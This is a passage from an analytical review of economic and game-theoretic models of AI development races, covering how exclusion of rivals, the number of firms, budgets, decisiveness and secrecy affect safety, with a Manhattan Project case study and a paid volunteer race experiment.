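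Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting in evaluators from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. An excluded rival would also have to trust their reports.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a METR assessment of risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If such agents can cause a disaster before deployment, a firm that races in secret creates danger before its rival can respond. The racing firm also faces that danger sooner, which would make secret racing somewhat less attractive.

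### Deploying for fear of coming second

In Tan's model, first circulated in December 2025, players choose only when to deploy an AI system; they do not advance towards it gradually. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, there is a catastrophe and each player loses D. If it is safe, the player who goes second gets a share S of the value.

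Deploying first is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. Letting the rival go first is worth SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term cancels, so going first is better when

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying is worth more than nothing, however, only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

The suicide region lies between these two values. If I = 1, D = 10, π = 1/2 and the second player gets nothing, the region runs from V = 2 to V = 12. A planner who counted the catastrophe's harm to both players would wait until V reached 22.

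Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his AI race, holding back gives no protection, because the rival's system is just as dangerous. For the same reason, he expects that greater fear of catastrophe after a limited AI accident would not by itself slow the race. A penalty that fell only on the player who deployed an uncertified system would not cancel out, but it would have to be 2D to remove the suicide region. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much if D were the harm from global ruin.

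The argument's weak point is that it compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. In the example above, with a V of 6, these are worth −3 and −5, but both players get 0 if neither deploys. A player who expected its rival to wait would wait too, so mutual restraint should also be an equilibrium, much like "Trust" in Roussel and his co-authors' model. Tan rules it out by assuming by default that the rival will accelerate once a race is under way. His result therefore describes what happens when each side is convinced that the other is about to deploy, but does not show that they must become convinced.

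This also explains why Tan reaches the opposite conclusion about fear from Roussel and his co-authors. In their model, a state that pauses makes disaster less likely, so it has more reason to pause when the disaster would be worse. In Tan's model, waiting only changes which player causes the disaster.

The catastrophe no longer cancels if a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Write π<sub>self</sub> for the probability that it gives its own system of being safe and π<sub>rival</sub> for the one it gives its rival's. If the second player gets nothing, going first rather than second is worth

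π<sub>self</sub>V − I + D(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*, the harm that a player believes it prevents by keeping its rival from deploying first. In the example, a player that rates its own system at 50% and its rival's at 45% will deploy at a V of 1 instead of 2. If it rates the rival's at 40%, it will deploy even if the system is worth nothing. The premium grows with D, so the player most afraid of a catastrophe can be the most eager to deploy.

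A player that believes its rival's system is less safe than its own may be right, in which case the risk is lower if it deploys first. But both players can believe this about each other, and then both deploy sooner than they would if they thought the two systems equally safe. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. These statements are poor evidence of motive, since a company that wanted to race for profit would have reason to say the same.

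The saviour premium matters for exclusion because distrust of China's safety practices, one argument for shutting it out, could also make a leader less willing to wait. A long lead could offset that reluctance. Tan expects that a leader with reliable proof that its rival can't deploy for a long time would again ask whether deployment was worth the risk, although a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

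### When the laggard's racing does harm

The case for letting a laggard race while the leader waits depends on when the laggard's carelessness becomes dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, it is dangerous only if the laggard catches up and then pushes past the threshold. In Roussel and his co-authors' model, it is dangerous only if the laggard wins, although racing makes a win more likely. In Tan's model, the laggard is dangerous as soon as it deploys. The same is true in Stafford and colleagues' multi-period game, where every attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge can end in disaster.

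The difference is large enough to change the conclusion about Subversion. If a racing state had a 15% chance of causing a disaster whether or not it won, the risk at a gap of 0.3 would be 15% instead of 2.7%, because pausing would protect the leader only from its own mistakes. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that a state might still build superintelligence after losing, but their model leaves this out.

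Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms share one safety threshold, so the firm that is behind in capability is always safer. This looks reasonable if safety knowledge spreads, because a laggard that reaches a given capability a year after the leader can then use everything the leader has learned about controlling it. Withholding chips from the laggard need not change this, but withholding safety research could. Suppose the laggard was 0.2 behind a leader at the threshold, but had access only to older safety research, so its own threshold was 0.3 lower. It would be 0.1 above its own threshold and in danger, even if the leader was perfectly careful.

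### Would winning be decisive?

Tan assumes that the player who comes second gets almost nothing, and Roussel and his co-authors set W to 1 in most of their examples. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. In their reconstruction, the case for racing assumes that the first state to control artificial general intelligence would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the world. They question whether winning would bring that much power. Without such an advantage, other countries could at least jointly resist the winner and might eventually catch up, so losing would be far less frightening.

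Rendall and colleagues describe several grounds for doubt. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. Sceptics of rapid change add that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production. But AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a very large one, and some analysts worry that it could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Both sides are predicting the effects of technology that does not yet exist. The doubters are also not a large independent group, since Dung has his own paper and is a co-author of both Rendall's and Roussel's.

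If the doubters are right, pausing becomes easier. In Roussel and his co-authors' model, with a gap of 0.3, the laggard joins a pause once C reaches 1.5 if W is 0.5, compared with 3.9 if W is 1. In Tan's example, letting the second player keep a quarter of the value raises the V at which players rush to deploy from 2 to 4. But firms can still have a motive to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can ever win anything decisive, yet firms race at low hazards because a more capable firm earns more.

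In each of these models, the players act on what they believe the prize is worth. Similarly, Rendall and his co-authors argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that defends exclusion as the way to lasting dominance may therefore raise the laggard's estimate of W and make it more willing to race, even if such dominance is unattainable.

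## How the number of developers and their resources affect safety

Most of the models discussed so far have two competitors and omit their budgets, so they do not show whether a lagging developer that is short of chips is safer or more dangerous. Several economic models include budgets, more than two competitors, or both.

### When more firms share the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", which hurts every firm. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

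A small example shows why. It is a new calculation, not theirs, but it gives the same main results. Each firm spends a share z of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its speed x, which is z times its budget, is its chance per year of reaching AGI. If it gets there first, it causes a disaster with probability z. A firm that wins safely gets V and the others get nothing, while a disaster costs every firm D. With a discount rate of r, firm *i* has an expected payoff of

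U<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub>(1 − z<sub>i</sub>)V − D∑x<sub>j</sub>z<sub>j</sub>)/(r + ∑x<sub>j</sub>),

where the sums include all the firms. Its best choice is

z<sub>i</sub> = (V − U<sub>i</sub>)/(2(V + D)).

A firm that expects to get more from the race spends a smaller share of its resources on speed, because it has less to gain by ending the race early. Splitting the industry into more firms lowers each firm's chance of winning, and therefore its expected payoff, so every firm spends a larger share on speed.

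The following table assumes that V is 100, D is 50 and the discount rate is 5% a year. If firms spent everything on speed, they would produce AGI in an average of 20 years with the small pool of resources and two years with the large pool.

| Number of firms | Disaster risk, small pool | Disaster risk, large pool | What AGI is worth to each firm, large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 17.7% | 73 |
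| 2 | 31.9% | 27.9% | 22 |
| 3 | 32.8% | 31.6% | 7 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 33.6% | 34.4% | −4 |
| 8 | 34.1% | 35.9% | −10 |

The last column shows a firm's average payoff when AGI arrives, before anyone knows which firm will build it. It reaches zero at four firms, which is the critical number in this example. With more than four firms, each would be better off on average if AGI never arrived.

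The firms still race because dropping out would leave them worse off. With five firms, AGI is worth −4 to each, but a firm that dropped out could expect −17, because its rivals' systems would still carry a 34% risk and it could no longer win. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. Bueno de Mesquita adds that the pressure to keep up may be why some AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development, since rules for everyone would relieve it.

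The effect of extra resources depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If AGI is worth having on average, the shorter wait raises each firm's expected payoff, which makes firms more careful. Otherwise, it lowers the payoff and they become less careful. Multiplying resources by ten cuts the risk from 31.9% to 27.9% with two firms, but raises it from 34.1% to 35.9% with eight.

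In the example, the critical number of firms is 2 + V/D. If a disaster is ten times as bad for a firm as victory is good, the critical number is 2.1, so three firms exceed it. A limit on everyone's computing power would then make AGI somewhat safer when it came. If firms feared disaster less, the same limit would make AGI more dangerous, though it would also come later.

Dziuda concludes that governments might do best to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. She and her co-authors also see benefits in a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down.

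### Denying resources to one rival

Chip controls take resources from only one competitor, and the competitors are unequal to begin with. AGI can then be worth having for the leader but not for the laggard, so the critical number no longer determines the effect of a loss of resources.

Take the example with two equal firms and the large pool, and cut only the laggard's budget.

| Laggard's budget | Leader's disaster risk if it wins | Laggard's disaster risk if it wins | Laggard's chance of winning | Overall risk |
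|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 27.9% | 27.9% | 50% | 27.9% |
| Half the leader's | 26.0% | 30.7% | 37% | 27.7% |
| A tenth of the leader's | 22.9% | 34.0% | 13% | 24.4% |

Cutting the laggard's budget makes the leader more careful because it expects more from the race, and the laggard less careful because it expects less. Both the buffer claim and the provocation claim are therefore true, but the laggard wins so seldom after a deep cut that the overall risk falls. A deep cut also doubles the average wait for AGI, from about 7 years to 15. A shallow cut achieves almost nothing. If the laggard loses only a fifth of its budget, the overall risk rises slightly, to 28.0%, because the industry has fewer resources while the laggard is still a serious competitor.

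*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds a similar pattern. In its model, which is solved numerically, competitors buy computing power and split their spending between safety and performance. Subsidizing a competitor that is much more productive or much more safety-conscious than the others often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat better can often be harmful. Export controls raise the rival's costs instead of lowering the leader's, so the result doesn't apply to them exactly, but it is another reason to doubt that a modest advantage for the safer side necessarily improves safety.

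Two assumptions in the example favour exclusion. The first is that safety depends on the share of its budget a firm spends on safety, so a small firm needs less safety research than a large one to be equally safe. If making a powerful system safe instead takes a fixed amount of research, a laggard with a tenth of the budget would be far more dangerous than it appears in the table. The second assumption is that enmity stays the same after the cut.

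### What makes racing labs go so fast

Firms hurry more when they have more rivals, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more competitors from which it can take the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure these two effects separately. It models three equal labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable.

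Going more slowly gives safety research more time, so in the baseline each extra month removes some danger. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger to reach a certain *hurdle*. For N racing labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the discount rate per month, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of what the whole industry will be worth. With three labs, it has these parts:

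- Discounting adds 0.25% a month, because labs want their profits sooner.
- Shared hazard adds 0.50%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction before it will wait.
- The contest adds 7.5%, because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning.

A racing lab therefore waits another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If a rule sets one pace for everyone, no lab gains an advantage by hurrying and the industry takes all the danger into account, so only the 0.25% remains. The takeoff lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the rule.

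The contest's large share of this sum comes from the model's calibration, not from measurement. κ is chosen so that racing labs put half their computing power into capability, a figure taken from a scenario. Discounting and shared hazard can't explain such a fast race, so the contest has to account for the rest. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which people become more impatient as existential risk grows, but even tripling the labs' discount rate would add only 1.5 points to the hurdle and change the balance little.

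The two causes also reinforce each other, so the contest's share of the blame depends on which one is removed first:

| What labs respond to | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second. Either cause alone produces a fairly slow race, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed, including its chance of the prize. If the race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest accounts for less than half of the gap when averaged over both orders.

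Adding labs speeds up the race and raises the risk. With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability and the risk is 53%. With four, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. In this model each new lab brings its own computing power, which increases the total, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that competition raises the risk even when the total stays the same. These percentages rest on illustrative numbers, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

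The two models differ more on restraint by a single firm. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. In *Prizes*, when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the risk to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Compulsory safety spending is also less effective than it looks. If every lab must raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they put the other 75% into capability, and the risk falls only to 54%.

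Publishing every discovery immediately would remove both causes of the race. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's systems, so each would have to consider all the danger it added. Labs acting in their own interest would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. This supports sharing all research among a consortium's members. But the model doesn't account for published discoveries also reaching the excluded rival, and a member that kept some research private would partly restore the race.

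### When extra competitors reduce recklessness

The claim that labs rush more when there are more of them depends on each lab giving less weight to the danger it creates as the number of labs grows. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger and doesn't discount it as others join, the contest part of the hurdle in *Prizes* peaks at three labs and then falls. Each lab may then slow down when another joins, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

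*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model without budgets, unlike the fixed-budget model that Polborn co-wrote. Each player chooses how much to restrict its technology, and fewer restrictions make it more powerful. All the players' technologies are in use at once, and the least restricted one determines the probability of disaster. A player that is stricter than its rivals therefore weakens itself without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction.

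Whether they can hold that level depends on the player most eager to win. Let v be what winning adds to this player's payoff, divided by what it would lose if a disaster occurred instead of a safe defeat. It will loosen its restrictions if making its technology 1% more powerful lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by less than

k(N − 1)v/(N(N + v)) percent,

where k is decisiveness and N is the number of players. At a v of 0.5 and a k of 1, this comes to 0.10 with two players, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five. Two players are the most reckless because a small advantage matters less when it has to beat several rivals. Each player, meanwhile, faces the whole of any extra danger it creates, however many others there are.

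Polborn notes that this result holds when winning is worth fairly little compared with the harm from a disaster. By his formula, three players are more reckless than two only when v exceeds 1, which is equivalent to an enmity above one half. If k is high enough, players drop all restrictions, however little they value victory.

In Polborn's model, the most eager player sets the level of restrictions for everyone. Excluding that player would help a great deal if it stopped the player from building a competing system, because the others could then agree on tighter restrictions. If the player kept building, exclusion would not help at all, and any extra enmity would lead every player to loosen its restrictions. Merely slowing a rival down therefore has no benefit in the model, because the rival's technology is as dangerous as anyone else's and no player lags behind the others.

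### Waiting to learn from a rival

Competition can also make a firm too slow to deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system in either of two periods. Early deployment reveals to the market whether a system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits can run its own tests, but the results may be wrong. Because the firms use similar technology, each can also learn about its own system from the other's experience.

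If a system has a 60% chance of being safe, and deploying it early earns a firm 100 if it is safe and costs the firm 200 if it is not, early deployment loses 20 on average. If a rival deploys a system with exactly the same flaws, the firm can wait and learn at no cost whether its own system is safe. Deploying early is then worthwhile only if it would add more than 33 to the firm's later profits when the system proves safe. If the first-mover advantage is smaller than that, each firm would prefer the other to deploy first, and neither may do so, even where both would earn more if both deployed early.

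With a larger advantage, firms may deploy too soon. If testing is perfect, they learn nothing from deploying early and both would do better to wait, but each may still deploy early for fear of losing customers. In some cases a firm does so only because it expects the other to. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little, and then to not deploying early at all, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

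In this model, firms are more likely to rush when their technology is similar, because an early firm gains most from its head start when both systems turn out safe. Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models probably inherit some of those models' flaws as well as their abilities. By Choi and his co-authors' reasoning, preventing this copying could weaken the motive to rush, but each side would also learn less from the other's mistakes.

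The argument for waiting works only if the first failure is survivable. Choi and his co-authors assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, so their result is most relevant to faulty or easily misused products. In the models where one disaster ends the game, a firm that waits for its rival's experiment may not have a chance to learn from it.

### Developers who copy success

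*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, so its developers imitate whoever is doing well, whereas those in all the models above work out their best choice. In each round a developer plays SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which makes its development s times as fast. Developers earn a little in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that has always played UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, but in the main version this loss does not harm others.

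In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Each developer wins the prize as often when everyone is careless as when everyone is careful. Careless developers get it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so universal care is better when p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours care only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because a careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half of it against another careless one. A careful developer gets half against another careful one and nothing against a careless one.

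If carelessness makes developers s = 1.5 times as fast, two developers would both be better off playing SAFE once p passes 33%, but they only learn to do so above 78%. With N developers in each race, they learn to play SAFE only above 1 − 1/(NHs), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This threshold is 94% for five developers, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, who then wins. The thresholds for short races stay the same if a setback also wipes out the careful developers' earnings, since a careful developer facing a careless one earns almost nothing anyway.

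Some developers in the model start out careful and turn careless only after a rival does. This makes no difference in a short race, because the rival has almost won by the time they respond. In a long race, where everyday earnings matter more than the prize, such developers help keep the population careful, as does monitoring that catches careless ones. Developers can even be too careful by the measure used by Han and his co-authors. With their usual numbers and no monitoring, developers would earn more by being careless whenever p is below 50%, but the threat of retaliation can keep them careful down to 25%. That measure counts only developers' earnings, so it is a poor guide for a technology that could harm everyone else.

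*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on a network, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. If each developer has the same number of rivals, as on a grid, the results hardly change. If a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes much rarer in both short and long races. It becomes rarer still when a developer's rivals also tend to compete with each other. Cimpeanu and his co-authors suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a well-connected minority of developers.

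These developers are equally able but differ in how many others they compete with, so the finding doesn't show that a wide capability gap makes a race safer. It does suggest that an excluded developer's position matters, because others are less likely to copy the habits of a developer with few competitors than those of one that competes with almost everybody.

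## What rivals know about each other's capabilities

In most of the models discussed so far, rivals can see how far ahead or behind they are. Excluding a rival can make that gap harder to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is usually safer than secrecy, but a check of their equations supports only part of that conclusion.

### Why luck makes teams more careful

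Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck to the one-shot race, and decisiveness, m, sets how often the team with the higher score wins.

If a team has probability p of winning, a small cut in its safety raises that probability by m × p × (1 − p) times the size of the cut, where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 10, cutting safety by 0.01 adds 2.5 percentage points in an even race, but only 0.9 if the team already has a 90% chance. Cutting safety therefore helps most in a close race, and it helps more when the race is more decisive.

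A team weighs this gain against the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. For two equally capable teams that know each other's capabilities, the gain and the risk balance at a safety level of 2/(me), where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, such teams take full precautions when decisiveness is 4 or less, but choose a safety level of only 0.2 when it is 20.

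Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, since a weaker team may find the answer first, and high when everyone knows the method and only has to carry it out. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, applies this to AI. A small lead may settle the race if developers can reach transformative AI by giving known algorithms more computing power, but it may not if they need new algorithms. Chip controls would do most to stop a rival from winning if more computing power is enough, but a rival that stayed close despite them would also make the race most dangerous in that case.

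### What rivals learn from disclosure

Disclosure makes teams compete less if it shows they are far apart, because neither can change the result much by cutting safety. If it shows they are close, they cut safety sharply. The following table shows new calculations from the equations for public information, at an enmity of 0.5.

| Gap that both teams can see | Risk of disaster with no luck | Risk at a decisiveness of 10 |
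|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes it much less harmful for teams to discover that they are equally capable, but it makes a wide capability gap somewhat more dangerous because the less capable team sometimes wins.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare public information, where teams know each other's capabilities, with private information, where each team knows only its own. They expect a team with private information to keep taking risks even when a lucky lead makes those risks less useful, because it never finds out that its rival is far behind. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6. Above that level it is more dangerous, because teams that know they are close in capability give up most of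 their precautions.

In the 2013 model, whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities depends on their enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. The newer claim is that sharing this information is safer unless the race is highly decisive.

### An error in the comparison

The formula for private information can't be right. If capabilities vary so little that all teams are practically equal, and everyone knows this, keeping capabilities private hides nothing, so private and public information should lead to the same safety level. But at an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, the equations for public information give a safety level of 0.20, while the formula for private information gives 0.14.

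The error arises because, in the derivation that Emery and colleagues give in the draft, luck changes a rival's capability before the rival chooses its safety level, whereas in the race they describe, luck affects the result after both teams have chosen. The published article uses the same formula.

The next table shows the risk of disaster in their main example. The corrected figures are new and approximate, and come from solving the race numerically with luck in the right place. (The draft gives the enmity for this example as 0.2, but its equations produce its numbers only at 0.9.)

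| Decisiveness | No information | Private, by their formula | Private, corrected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the correction, private information is safer than public information at both levels of decisiveness, and the two are equally dangerous when there is no luck. A team that can't see its rival's capability has to allow for the rival being close or distant, so it avoids the drastic safety cuts that teams make when they know they are evenly matched.

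Public information is still safer than secrecy in the race without luck when capabilities vary little and enmity is below 1. But the correction removes the main support for the claim that openness is better whenever luck plays a large part. It does not change the two effects of disclosure or the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

If excluding a rival hides capabilities, the secrecy does harm when rivals would otherwise have learned that the gap between them is wide, and it may help when they would have learned that it is narrow.

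### When the loser can cause a disaster too

Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser cause a disaster as well by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. The winner's level has weight γ, between one half and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ.

Risk rises as the loser's weight grows, for two reasons. The loser is usually the weaker team, which tends to take fewer precautions. Each team also has less reason to be careful, because its own safety level now decides only part of the outcome. When no team knows any capabilities, this second effect multiplies every team's safety level by

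γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With equal weights and an enmity of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.75. Teams that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 choose 0.6, so the risk doubles from 20% to 40%. At an enmity of 1, the multiplier is 0.5, because a team then sees no value in making its rival's victory safer.

Emery and his co-authors expect the losing team to matter little if one team reaches transformative AI through a sudden discovery while the others are still working on fairly safe systems. The loser would matter more if progress were gradual and it were almost as capable as the winner when the race ended. In that case, excluding a rival achieves less than one would expect from its lower chance of winning, because its system could still do harm.

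Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider rivals that mind a disaster less, which they think may be true of autocracies. Their evidence is that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which is only weakly relevant to AI accidents. If the laggard minds a disaster only 80% as much, it behaves as if its enmity were 0.625 instead of 0.5. With a visible gap of 0.3 and no element of luck, the leader's safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.48.

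### Misjudging the gap

In these models, a team with private information doesn't know its rivals' capabilities, but it does know how likely each possible level of capability is. After an exclusion, a leader might instead be confident in a wrong estimate of its rival's capability.

The example below is a new calculation. It uses the formula for the race without luck, in which the leader's safety level is Δ/e, with enmity (e) set at 0.5. The leader acts on the gap it perceives, while the laggard knows the real gap and the leader's safety level.

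| Real gap | Gap the leader perceives | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Laggard, with a safety level just under 0.5 | 50% |

A leader that underestimates its lead doubles the risk for no gain, because it would also have won with a safety level of 0.6. If it instead overestimates a small lead, it loses the race. The laggard can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5, and does so because winning is worth 0.5 to it and losing only 0.3.

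The result is still safer than the 0.2 that accurate knowledge would have produced. Even the leader is slightly better off, with an expected payoff of 0.25 instead of 0.20.

This works only if the overestimate is large. If the leader mistakes a gap of 0.1 for 0.12, it chooses a safety level of 0.24, and the laggard wins with a safety level just under 0.14. The risk is then 86%, higher than with accurate knowledge. The mistake makes the race safer only if the leader perceives a gap of more than 0.15.

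If the leader's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, average safety falls by half the real gap, whatever the size of the error. This holds as long as the leader neither believes itself behind nor reaches full safety. At a gap of 0.3, the average risk is 55% instead of 40%.

This could cancel much of the benefit of exclusion. If exclusion widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 and both sides can still see the gap, the risk falls from 60% to 40%. If exclusion also makes the leader's estimate unreliable in this way, the risk falls only to 55%. The example leaves out that a leader that knew its estimate was poor could allow for that. Secrecy can also undermine a truce, as the lag before deployment does in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

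### Secrecy in two Cold War races

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy made a race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. American officials could not find out the real numbers and believed they were losing, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

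Their other case involves exclusion. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, and the United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa still secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far its weapons program had advanced, and no race followed.

Both cases fit the idea that a country's beliefs about the gap affect how hard it competes. They are weaker evidence about safety because they concern how many weapons countries built rather than how carefully.

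### The German bomb that was never built

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bomb, began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did.

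The United States decided that year to move from research to building a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and it never set up an industrial programme. The United States was therefore racing against a rival that had largely dropped out. German officials saw no need to race because they doubted that anyone else would succeed either.

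Emery-Xu and his co-authors think decisiveness rose as the United States worked towards an atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project then rose sharply, reaching 0.4% of national output by 1944, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that safety received a smaller share of the effort. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry.

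By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic programme was not a serious threat. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but would not treat the matter as settled while any doubt remained.

The Alsos Mission, a team that searched for German nuclear research as Allied troops advanced, found stronger evidence in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later wrote that documents found at Strasbourg were "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons.

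Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down once it was clear that there was no race with Germany, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who then left Los Alamos. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

The record on safety is less clear. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was unlikely, though some worry remained until the test. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also cite Daniel Ellsberg's view that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was certain.

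In the race models, a leader that discovers it has a large lead becomes more careful. The United States learned of its lead over Germany when the Manhattan Project was already at full size and there was a second enemy it could use the bomb against. This knowledge might have mattered more at the start. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the research, as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. If exclusion hides a rival's weakness in the early years of a race, learning of it later may not undo the harm.

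## Experiments and simulation games

In race models, competitors work out their best choice or copy whoever is doing well. To see what people do in practice, researchers have paid volunteers to race each other and have run role-playing games about AI policy. They have also had language models play the volunteers' game.

### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made an online game from an evolutionary race model that Han had developed earlier with other colleagues. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

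Each participant runs a company that races against another participant's. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. They then see each other's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which makes the average length nine rounds.

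The company with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2. In each round, an Unsafe move also earns 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the rival does. At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. This maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe in half its rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. If the companies tie, they split the prize and both risk a setback, but a company that loses the race faces no such risk.

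Two players who always play Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always play Unsafe can expect 61 points each at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. At the two higher levels, both would therefore do better if they both played Safe.

### The predictions that failed

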